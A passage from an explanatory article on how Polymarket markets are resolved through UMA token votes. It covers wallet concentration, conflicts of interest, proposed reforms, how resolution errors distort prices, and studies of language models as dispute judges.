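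The findings on concentration agree much more closely. The Journal found that the ten largest wallets cast more than half of the votes in most disputes. Bloomberg's *Nine anonymous crypto whales gain control over Polymarket dispute outcomes worth billions*, by Nicole and Pogkas, reported that nine wallets had "effectively gained control over who wins and loses" in the most contested markets. Those wallets cast roughly half of all UMA votes on Polymarket disputes over three years, according to Outlook Money's *How Nine Crypto Wallets Influence Billion-Dollar Polymarket Disputes*. CryptoRank adds that the analysis covered more than 6,400 addresses and that the nine were on the winning side of nearly every dispute they voted on.

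An answer needs 65% of the votes to pass. If the nine wallets held half of the stake and voted together, they would need another 15 percentage points to pass an answer, but they could block any answer they opposed because everyone else combined would have only 50%. CryptoRank also says this small minority determined the result of all of the roughly 230 disputes in April 2026, but vote totals alone cannot establish that.

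Nine wallets do not necessarily represent nine people, because one person can use several wallets and one wallet can vote on behalf of many people. UMA.rocks, for example, pools holders' tokens and delegates their votes to a committee. It has cast about 8% of the votes in recent disputes, according to ReadOn.

UMA co-founder Lambur told Barron's that the conflicted votes had not changed any result and were "meaningless to the final resolution". Polymarket said UMA's process offers transparent accountability without relying on a single central decision-maker.

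### What the voting records can show

An analyst could easily test Lambur's claim by reversing the ballots of everyone with a bet in each vote and checking whether the winning answer still had 65% of the stake. Devor does not identify any vote in the sample that conflicted voters decided. But this test would not measure their influence on other voters. Someone who persuades others on Discord can change the result even if their own tokens don't affect it.

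The perfect match between bets and votes in the Barron's sample is less damning than it looks, because honest voters would often produce it too. Someone who thinks the rules favor No has good reason both to buy No shares and to vote No. Nobody in the 36 markets voted against their own bet, even though the evidence must have turned against some of them. This may be because trading continues during a dispute, so people who changed their minds could have sold their shares before voting, leaving mostly those who still believed in their side.

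Trading histories could help show whether UMA holders vote out of belief or self-interest. The most useful purchases are those made before the disputed event, because they reflect a forecast about the world rather than a reading of the rules. If these buyers later voted for their own side much more often than voters without bets did in the same dispute, self-interest would be the likely reason. It would also suggest self-interest if voters with large positions stuck to their side after a clarification went against them while voters with small positions switched.

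The winning record of the nine large wallets is just as ambiguous. They may win because their tokens decide the vote or because they predict it well. Many disputes are also easy to resolve. Of 3,323 past UMA votes that Liu and colleagues classified, 54% ended in "too early", which voters can usually determine by checking whether the event or deadline has passed. Because the wallets' record includes so many routine votes, it is weak evidence of whether they can sway contested ones.

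Large holders can also end up on the winning side by following Polymarket. *Polymarket Isn’t a Prediction Market for the Real World* describes a 2026 market on whether a suicide note by Jeffrey Epstein would be released by 8 May. After Polymarket added a clarification that the evidence was not satisfactory, the answer flipped from Yes to No, and voters cited the clarification as their reason. If large and small holders all defer to Polymarket, the large ones will keep winning without swaying the outcome.

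Researchers could look at hard disputes in which the large wallets voted differently or one of them did not vote. If the results matched the largest wallet's vote even when most other voters had favored the opposite answer, that wallet was deciding them. Researchers could also compare small voters who committed their ballots before a large holder spoke on Discord with those who committed afterwards. The blockchain records when each voter commits a ballot, and the later reveal shows how they voted. A shift towards the large holder's answer, with no clarification or news in between, would be good evidence of influence.

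Voting power is currently concentrated enough that a few wallets can probably block an answer, or pass one with modest support from other voters. The concentration figures do not show that these wallets have used this power to override the facts.

### Three possible remedies

One remedy would be to ban people from voting on markets they have bet on, or at least require them to disclose their bets. Scout, a UMA.rocks committee member whom the service removed over manipulation allegations, denied wrongdoing but admitted regularly voting on markets where Scout had a bet. Scout told the Journal that the only alternative to traders with a conflict of interest was "morons with no conflict of interest". Scout thought voters without money at stake spend "five minutes max" on research.

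The rewards probably give disinterested voters little reason to research a question carefully. When 80% of the stake backs the winning answer, a voter with 10,000 UMA earns only about $1.30 from the slashed minority, which pays for between six and seven minutes' work at $12 an hour. Traders have a stronger incentive to research, but mainly before they buy. After buying, a trader profits if the chosen side wins, whether or not it is right.

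A ban would also be hard to enforce because most voters are anonymous and can bet from a fresh wallet. It might mainly catch people who don't hide their bets, and encourage others to break the links between wallets that let journalists detect conflicts. UMA would also have to change how it counts votes, since staked tokens that abstain count against the leading answer.

Liu and colleagues propose a second review that can punish a wrong majority. After a challenge, their protocol would estimate the possible gain from the market's open interest and require enough stake to cover it. It would then offer a reward, and the vote would go ahead only if enough voters committed their tokens. Traders would receive their payouts as soon as the vote was decided, but the winning voters' stake would stay locked for a time. Anyone who thought the result wrong could post a bond and appeal to a trusted reviewer.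 If the reviewer found the vote objectively wrong, the original payout would stand, but the voters behind it would lose their stake, which would compensate the traders they had harmed.

The cost appears manageable. In simulations based on past disputes, with an average research cost of $4 per voter, a reward of about $480 was enough for 99% of the markets with sufficient stake, which is less than one typical $750 bond. At an average of $1 per voter, about $120 was enough.

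The proposal would have suited the minerals market, where the answer contradicted the facts and No holders received nothing, but it would not settle disputes over wording. Liu and colleagues assume that each market has one correct answer that voters can verify, and that the reviewer decides correctly. They say the suit and Strategy markets may not fit the first assumption. For markets too large for the available stake, they suggest sending the question directly to the reviewer. At the token price in the example above, the Strategy market would have gone to the reviewer, so the most valuable disputes would depend on a trusted authority rather than the token vote.

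Kalshi, a rival exchange regulated in the United States, has the final say over how all its markets resolve. It told Barron's that it tries to avoid disputes by writing contracts that provide for "all possible event scenarios". Keeping control of resolutions protects traders from token holders who have bet on the outcome, and gives traders an identifiable company to hold responsible. It also requires staff to deal with every market and leaves traders exposed to the company's own mistakes or interests. Domer, a veteran prediction-market trader, told Devor that neither Kalshi nor Polymarket had worked out how to resolve markets properly.

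Polymarket already has some control over resolutions through its clarifications, but its terms of use say it is "not responsible for any disputes related to the resolution of any Contracts". Chepkova notes that outsourcing disputes also helped Polymarket argue that it was a decentralised offshore platform outside the reach of the US derivatives regulator. Taking full control of resolutions would make decisions easier to attribute to Polymarket but would weaken that argument.

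### The promised reforms

In February 2025, a month before the minerals vote, UMA and Polymarket announced a research project with EigenLayer, which lets people secure other services with crypto they have already staked. According to The Block's *EigenLayer, Polymarket and UMA collaborate on 'next-gen oracle'* (2025), the partners hoped to handle disputes better and increase the system's capacity.

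The main reform that followed, the list of approved proposers, did not change who could vote or how much their votes counted. Its first version included employees of Polymarket and of Risk Labs, UMA's developer, and The Block reported criticism that the list was a step towards centralisation. In March 2026 Polymarket's chief executive, Shayne Coplan, called the dispute process "messy" and promised unspecified improvements, according to ReadOn. By May, Risk Labs had paused its promised governance reforms, according to CryptoRank's summary of the Bloomberg report.

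UMA's dispute process was still in use on 6 December 2026. That day, EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reported that a market on wallets attributed to bitcoin's creator had entered final review after challenges to two proposals to resolve it as Yes.

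## What a Polymarket price forecasts

A Polymarket share pays according to the recorded resolution, so its price is a forecast of that resolution. Readers usually want a forecast of the event itself. The two differ whenever a market might resolve Yes although the event did not happen (a false Yes), or No although it did (a false No). Let *p* be the chance of the event, *y* the chance of a false Yes if the event does not happen, and *n* the chance of a false No if it does. Leaving aside fees and any extra return that traders want for taking risks, a Yes share should cost

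price = *p*(1 − *n*) + (1 − *p*)*y*.

Suppose an event has a 2% chance of happening, and the market has a 3% chance of resolving Yes if it doesn't happen and a 1% chance of resolving No if it does. Correct Yes resolutions contribute 0.02 × 0.99, or about 2 cents, to the price of a Yes share, and false ones contribute 0.98 × 0.03, or about 2.9 cents. The share should therefore trade at about 4.9 cents, and a reader who takes that as the event's probability will think the event more than twice as likely as it is.

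If an event has a 50% chance of happening and the market has a 1% chance of resolving wrongly in each direction, the price of a Yes share is 49.5 cents from correct resolutions plus 0.5 cents from wrong ones, or 50 cents. The errors cancel out in the price, but one such market in a hundred will pay the wrong side.

| Chance of the event | Price with 1% false Yes, 1% false No | Price with 3% false Yes, 1% false No | Price with 10% false Yes, 10% false No |
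|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0¢ | 3.0¢ | 10.0¢ |
| 2% | 3.0¢ | 4.9¢ | 11.6¢ |
| 50% | 50.0¢ | 51.0¢ | 50.0¢ |
| 90% | 89.2¢ | 89.4¢ | 82.0¢ |
| 98% | 97.0¢ | 97.1¢ | 88.4¢ |

Prices are distorted most for unlikely events, because a false Yes is possible in nearly every case and the chance of the event adds almost nothing to the price. Even an impossible event should trade at *y*. In principle a reader could calculate *p* = (price − *y*)/(1 − *y* − *n*), but nobody publishes *y* and *n* for a market. A price of 4.9 cents is equally consistent with an event probability of about 5% and no risk of a false Yes, or a probability of 2% and a 3% risk.

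The risk of a false No and the cost of locking up money until the market resolves both keep the Yes price of a nearly certain event below a dollar. *When Certainty Is Not Worth It* (2026) estimates that cost from markets whose outcome is nearly certain, then divides other prices by the resulting discount factor. If a certain dollar a year away sells for 95 cents, a price of 57 cents corresponds to a probability of 60%. A 95-cent price on a nearly certain event could therefore reflect the wait, a 5% risk of a false No, or some of both.

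### Unlikely events and vague questions

The market on wallets attributed to bitcoin's creator, Satoshi Nakamoto, might resolve Yes even if Satoshi's own coins didn't move. According to EconoTimes, its rules depend on activity in wallets that Arkham, a blockchain analytics company, identifies as Satoshi's. If Arkham mislabelled a wallet, its real owner could trigger a Yes by moving some coins. Anyone using the price to judge whether Satoshi is active has to allow for that possibility. Even if it is unlikely, it could account for most of a price of a few cents.

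Vague wording raises both *y* and *n*. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* discusses a market on whether Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, would be out of power. The market counted him as out if he was "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which, read literally, might include missing a key meeting because he was stuck in an elevator for half an hour. Few traders would expect voters to accept that reading, but thousands of markets resolve each month, and some will depend on a case nearly as odd. The disputed word can also be central to the question. *Polymarket's $345 million Iran peace bet is stuck because nobody can agree* (Dina, 2026) describes a market that required a "permanent" peace deal when the parties had only an interim agreement.

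A market's structure can make an error unavoidable. *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* (2025), a study of Polymarket trading, mentions the 2024 World Blitz chess championship, whose organisers declared both Magnus Carlsen and Ian Nepomniachtchi winners. The market could record only one winner, so one player's shares had to pay nothing, however carefully anyone voted on the outcome.

### The Trump-Xi market

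The March 2026 market on whether Trump would talk to Xi, which Devor valued at about $12 million in contracts, shows how much the two probabilities can differ. On 29 March the price of Yes rose to 96.5% after a large voter's announcement on Discord.

Without fresh news, traders had little reason to change their minds about whether the two men had talked, but they did change their minds about how the market would resolve. Suppose they thought there was a 60% chance of a qualifying conversation. Even if such a conversation guaranteed a Yes resolution, a price of 96.5 cents would require 0.6 + 0.4*y* = 0.965, where *y* is the chance of a Yes resolution without one. That makes *y* about 91%, so traders would have had to expect a Yes resolution almost regardless of whether the conversation had happened.

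The No resolution that followed Polymarket's clarification is defensible if the test was what credible outlets had reported, but it doesn't establish that the call between Trump and Xi never took place. The price on 29 March mainly reflected how traders expected UMA's voters to vote, rather than whether the call had happened.

### How often markets reach a vote

Polymarket told Devor that 0.21% of its markets, or about one in 480, had triggered a UMA vote in the 12 months to May 2026. If a tenth of those votes had gone wrong, about one market in 4,800 would have had a false result. That estimate excludes false answers that nobody challenged, and no published figure shows how common those are. For an ordinary market with clear rules, resolution risk is probably too small to matter unless the price is very close to 0 or 100.

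In the 0.21% figure, a $100 market counts as much as a $100 million one. The Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Insider Risks in Polymarket Political Markets* (2026) reports that the median Polymarket market had a trading volume of $5,817 and the average was $108,866. The number of new crypto markets had also grown almost a hundredfold, and these tend to be small. The many small, simple markets lower the percentage that reach a vote without making the prominent ones any safer.

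Disputed markets are much larger than average. The 230 contracts that UMA votes settled in April 2026 had more than $1 billion in total volume, according to Outlook Money. That is a mean of over $4.3 million each, about 40 times ACDC's average. If the same ratio held all year, the 0.21% of markets that went to a vote would have accounted for roughly 8% of trading. This estimate is rough because the two averages cover different periods and disputes attract trading, but it is a better guide than 0.21% to the markets that journalists quote.

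The number of disputes is rising, though the published counts look inconsistent. Devor reports 354 UMA votes on Polymarket questions in March 2026, more than triple a year earlier. Outlook Money reports 230 contracts for April, up from 79 six months before. The Defiant counted more than 1,150 disputed markets in 2026 by early June, more than in all of 2025.

The March figure counts votes, while the other two count markets. One market can produce several votes, because UMA's voters also rule on the first challenged proposal, even when their answer affects only the bonds, and a "too early" result can lead to another proposal and another vote. The Defiant's total averages about 230 markets a month, close to the April count.

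Voters do not decide the payout of every disputed market. In Nechepurenko's blockchain records, which run to the end of November 2025, a first challenge sent about 1,400 questions back for a new proposal. About 180 second-round proposals were challenged again, or roughly one for every eight of those questions. In most of the other cases, the new proposal settled the question.

Many disputes are routine even when they reach a vote. Liu and colleagues classified 54% of past votes as "too early", 25% as Yes, 19% as No and 2% as unknown. For example, Betmoar's *UMA Disputed Markets Dashboard* showed a vote on a premature proposal in a market on whether Uruguay would beat Cabo Verde by six or more goals at the 2026 World Cup. The market had $132 in trading volume, and every vote revealed by then was for "too early".

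These percentages don't measure how often voters are wrong. In the minerals market, voters chose Yes when the right answer was "too early", so a tally like this would count it as an ordinary Yes.

### Language models and UMA's answers

An independent judge might help to estimate the error rate. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (Wen, Zhou and Huang, April 2026) tests language models in that role. Five models with web search judged how 259 disputed Polymarket markets, all since resolved, should resolve under their rules. Each model answered three times per market, and its majority answer counted. DeepSeek V3.1 matched the recorded resolution in 232 markets, or 89.6%. Qwen Max and Claude 4.5 Sonnet were within two percentage points of that, while the search version of GPT-4o matched only 71%. All five models are at least a year old, so current ones might well match more often.

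The study measures how often a model agrees with UMA, which can differ from how often the model is right. It treats the recorded resolution as the truth, so a model that correctly found no minerals deal in March 2025 would be marked wrong, and a model that matched UMA every time would repeat all of UMA's mistakes. Each of the 27 markets where DeepSeek disagreed with UMA is an error by the model, an error by UMA, or a question with no clear answer, and someone would have to check the evidence to find out which.

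The 89.6% may also be inflated for two other reasons. The models were told to search only for information from before UMA's decision, but a model could still have found a report of the result. The 259 markets also include some that resolved after a single dispute, when nobody challenged the second proposal. In those cases the model only had to match an unopposed proposal, which is probably easier than matching the result of a divided vote.

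Wen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict disputes from a market's rules. They showed four models the rules and dates of 549 disputed markets and 549 undisputed ones, so guessing would score 50%. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 57%. GPT-4o scored 40%, so reversing its answers would have scored 60%, higher than Claude. The rules therefore seem to contain only a little information about which markets people will dispute.

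Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes arise mainly from events and conflicting reports, and that the clarity of the rules isn't decisive. That may be true of disputes in general, but their data include every challenge, even those against premature proposals. Someone can propose a football score before kick-off even when the market's rules are clear. A fairer test of whether vague wording causes false resolutions would include only disputes over meaning.

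Research on other platforms has the same difficulty. Kota (2026), in *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, tested models on 1,189 questions from Kalshi, using Kalshi's resolutions as the answer key. The models scored above 92% on sports and financial questions but below 67% on questions about crypto and companies. The lower scores could mean that the models struggled with those subjects or that Kalshi's rulings on them were more debatable.

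### Why calibration hides resolution errors

Forecasters are usually judged on calibration. Prices are well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the markets trading at 70 cents turn out Yes. Studies normally count a market as Yes if the platform resolved it Yes, so their calibration results don't show whether any markets were resolved incorrectly.

In 1,000 markets like the first example, each on an event with a 2% chance and priced at 4.9 cents, about 20 of the events happen on average, and the platform records nearly all of them as Yes. It also records about 29 false Yes results. The total is about 49 Yes resolutions, or 4.9%, which matches the price, so the market looks perfectly calibrated. But only about 2% of the events happened, and about 60% of the Yes resolutions are false.

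Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket and found that prices in political markets are too close to 50%. Resolution risk also pulls prices toward 50%, as the table above shows, but it could explain Le's result only if traders overestimate it. If they judge the risk correctly, false resolutions shift how often each outcome is recorded by as much as the risk shifts prices, and no calibration error appears.

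In March 2025 Polymarket reported 90.4% accuracy one month before resolution, counting a price as correct if it was on the right side of 50%. Another weakness of this headline figure is that 74% of the platform's settled Yes-or-No markets resolved No (Fan, Sun and Zhao, 2026, *Whether Is Not When*). Someone who always predicted No would therefore have scored 74% without knowing anything about the events.

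In this October 2026 study, Fan and colleagues dated events from news reports instead. For each of 208 unscheduled geopolitical events, an AI agent searched the web twice for the earliest report that met the market's rules, and a third search settled any disagreement. One day before the first report, prices had correctly predicted only 56% of these events, but all 51 of the central-bank decisions used for comparison.

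Dating events this way avoids counting the time spent on a dispute as advance warning. By Nechepurenko's figures, settlement typically came about three to four days after a second challenge. In a market that took that long to settle, a price taken "one day before resolution" would date from after the event, when traders were already betting on the vote.

The news dates also provide a partial check on UMA. Fan and colleagues applied them to the deadlines in related markets and reproduced 98% of the platform's resolutions. The remaining 2% is not an estimate of UMA's error rate, because they started from markets that had resolved Yes and dropped events whose dates conflicted with the market. Their method can detect events placed on the wrong side of a deadline, but it would miss most cases in which a market resolved Yes for an event that never happened.

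### How to read a price

It is best to read the rules first, including any clarifications, because the title may describe a different event. A reader can then look for the word most likely to cause an argument, such as "agree", "suit" or "permanent", and ask whether the named source would settle it. If a plausible event could satisfy the rules but not the title, or the reverse, the price includes the chance of that event. When the price is below about 5 cents, it is safer to conclude that traders think the event is unlikely than to rely on the exact number.

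A contract's price also depends on its deadline. Fan and colleagues found that a week before the United States struck Iran on 28 February 2026, the contract for a strike by that date traded at 20 cents, the one for 31 March at 63 cents and the one for 31 December at 75 cents. Someone who saw only the first price might have thought that traders considered a strike unlikely, when they thought it likely but not so soon. When Polymarket lists the same question with several deadlines, the prices are easier to interpret together.

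After someone challenges a proposal, the price mainly forecasts the ruling. The last price before the disputed event is then a better record of what traders expected, and news reports are a better source on what happened. Even before a challenge, a sharp price move without news may mean that traders are reacting to something on Discord.

Prices on other platforms can help if their rules match Polymarket's. If an event trades at 5 cents on Polymarket and 2 cents on Kalshi, traders may disagree about the event, or one market's rules may count more outcomes as Yes. UMA's voters cannot directly affect Kalshi's price, though that price includes the risk of Kalshi's own mistakes. Close agreement between the two prices is reassuring about UMA, but much less so if both markets depend on the same ambiguous word.
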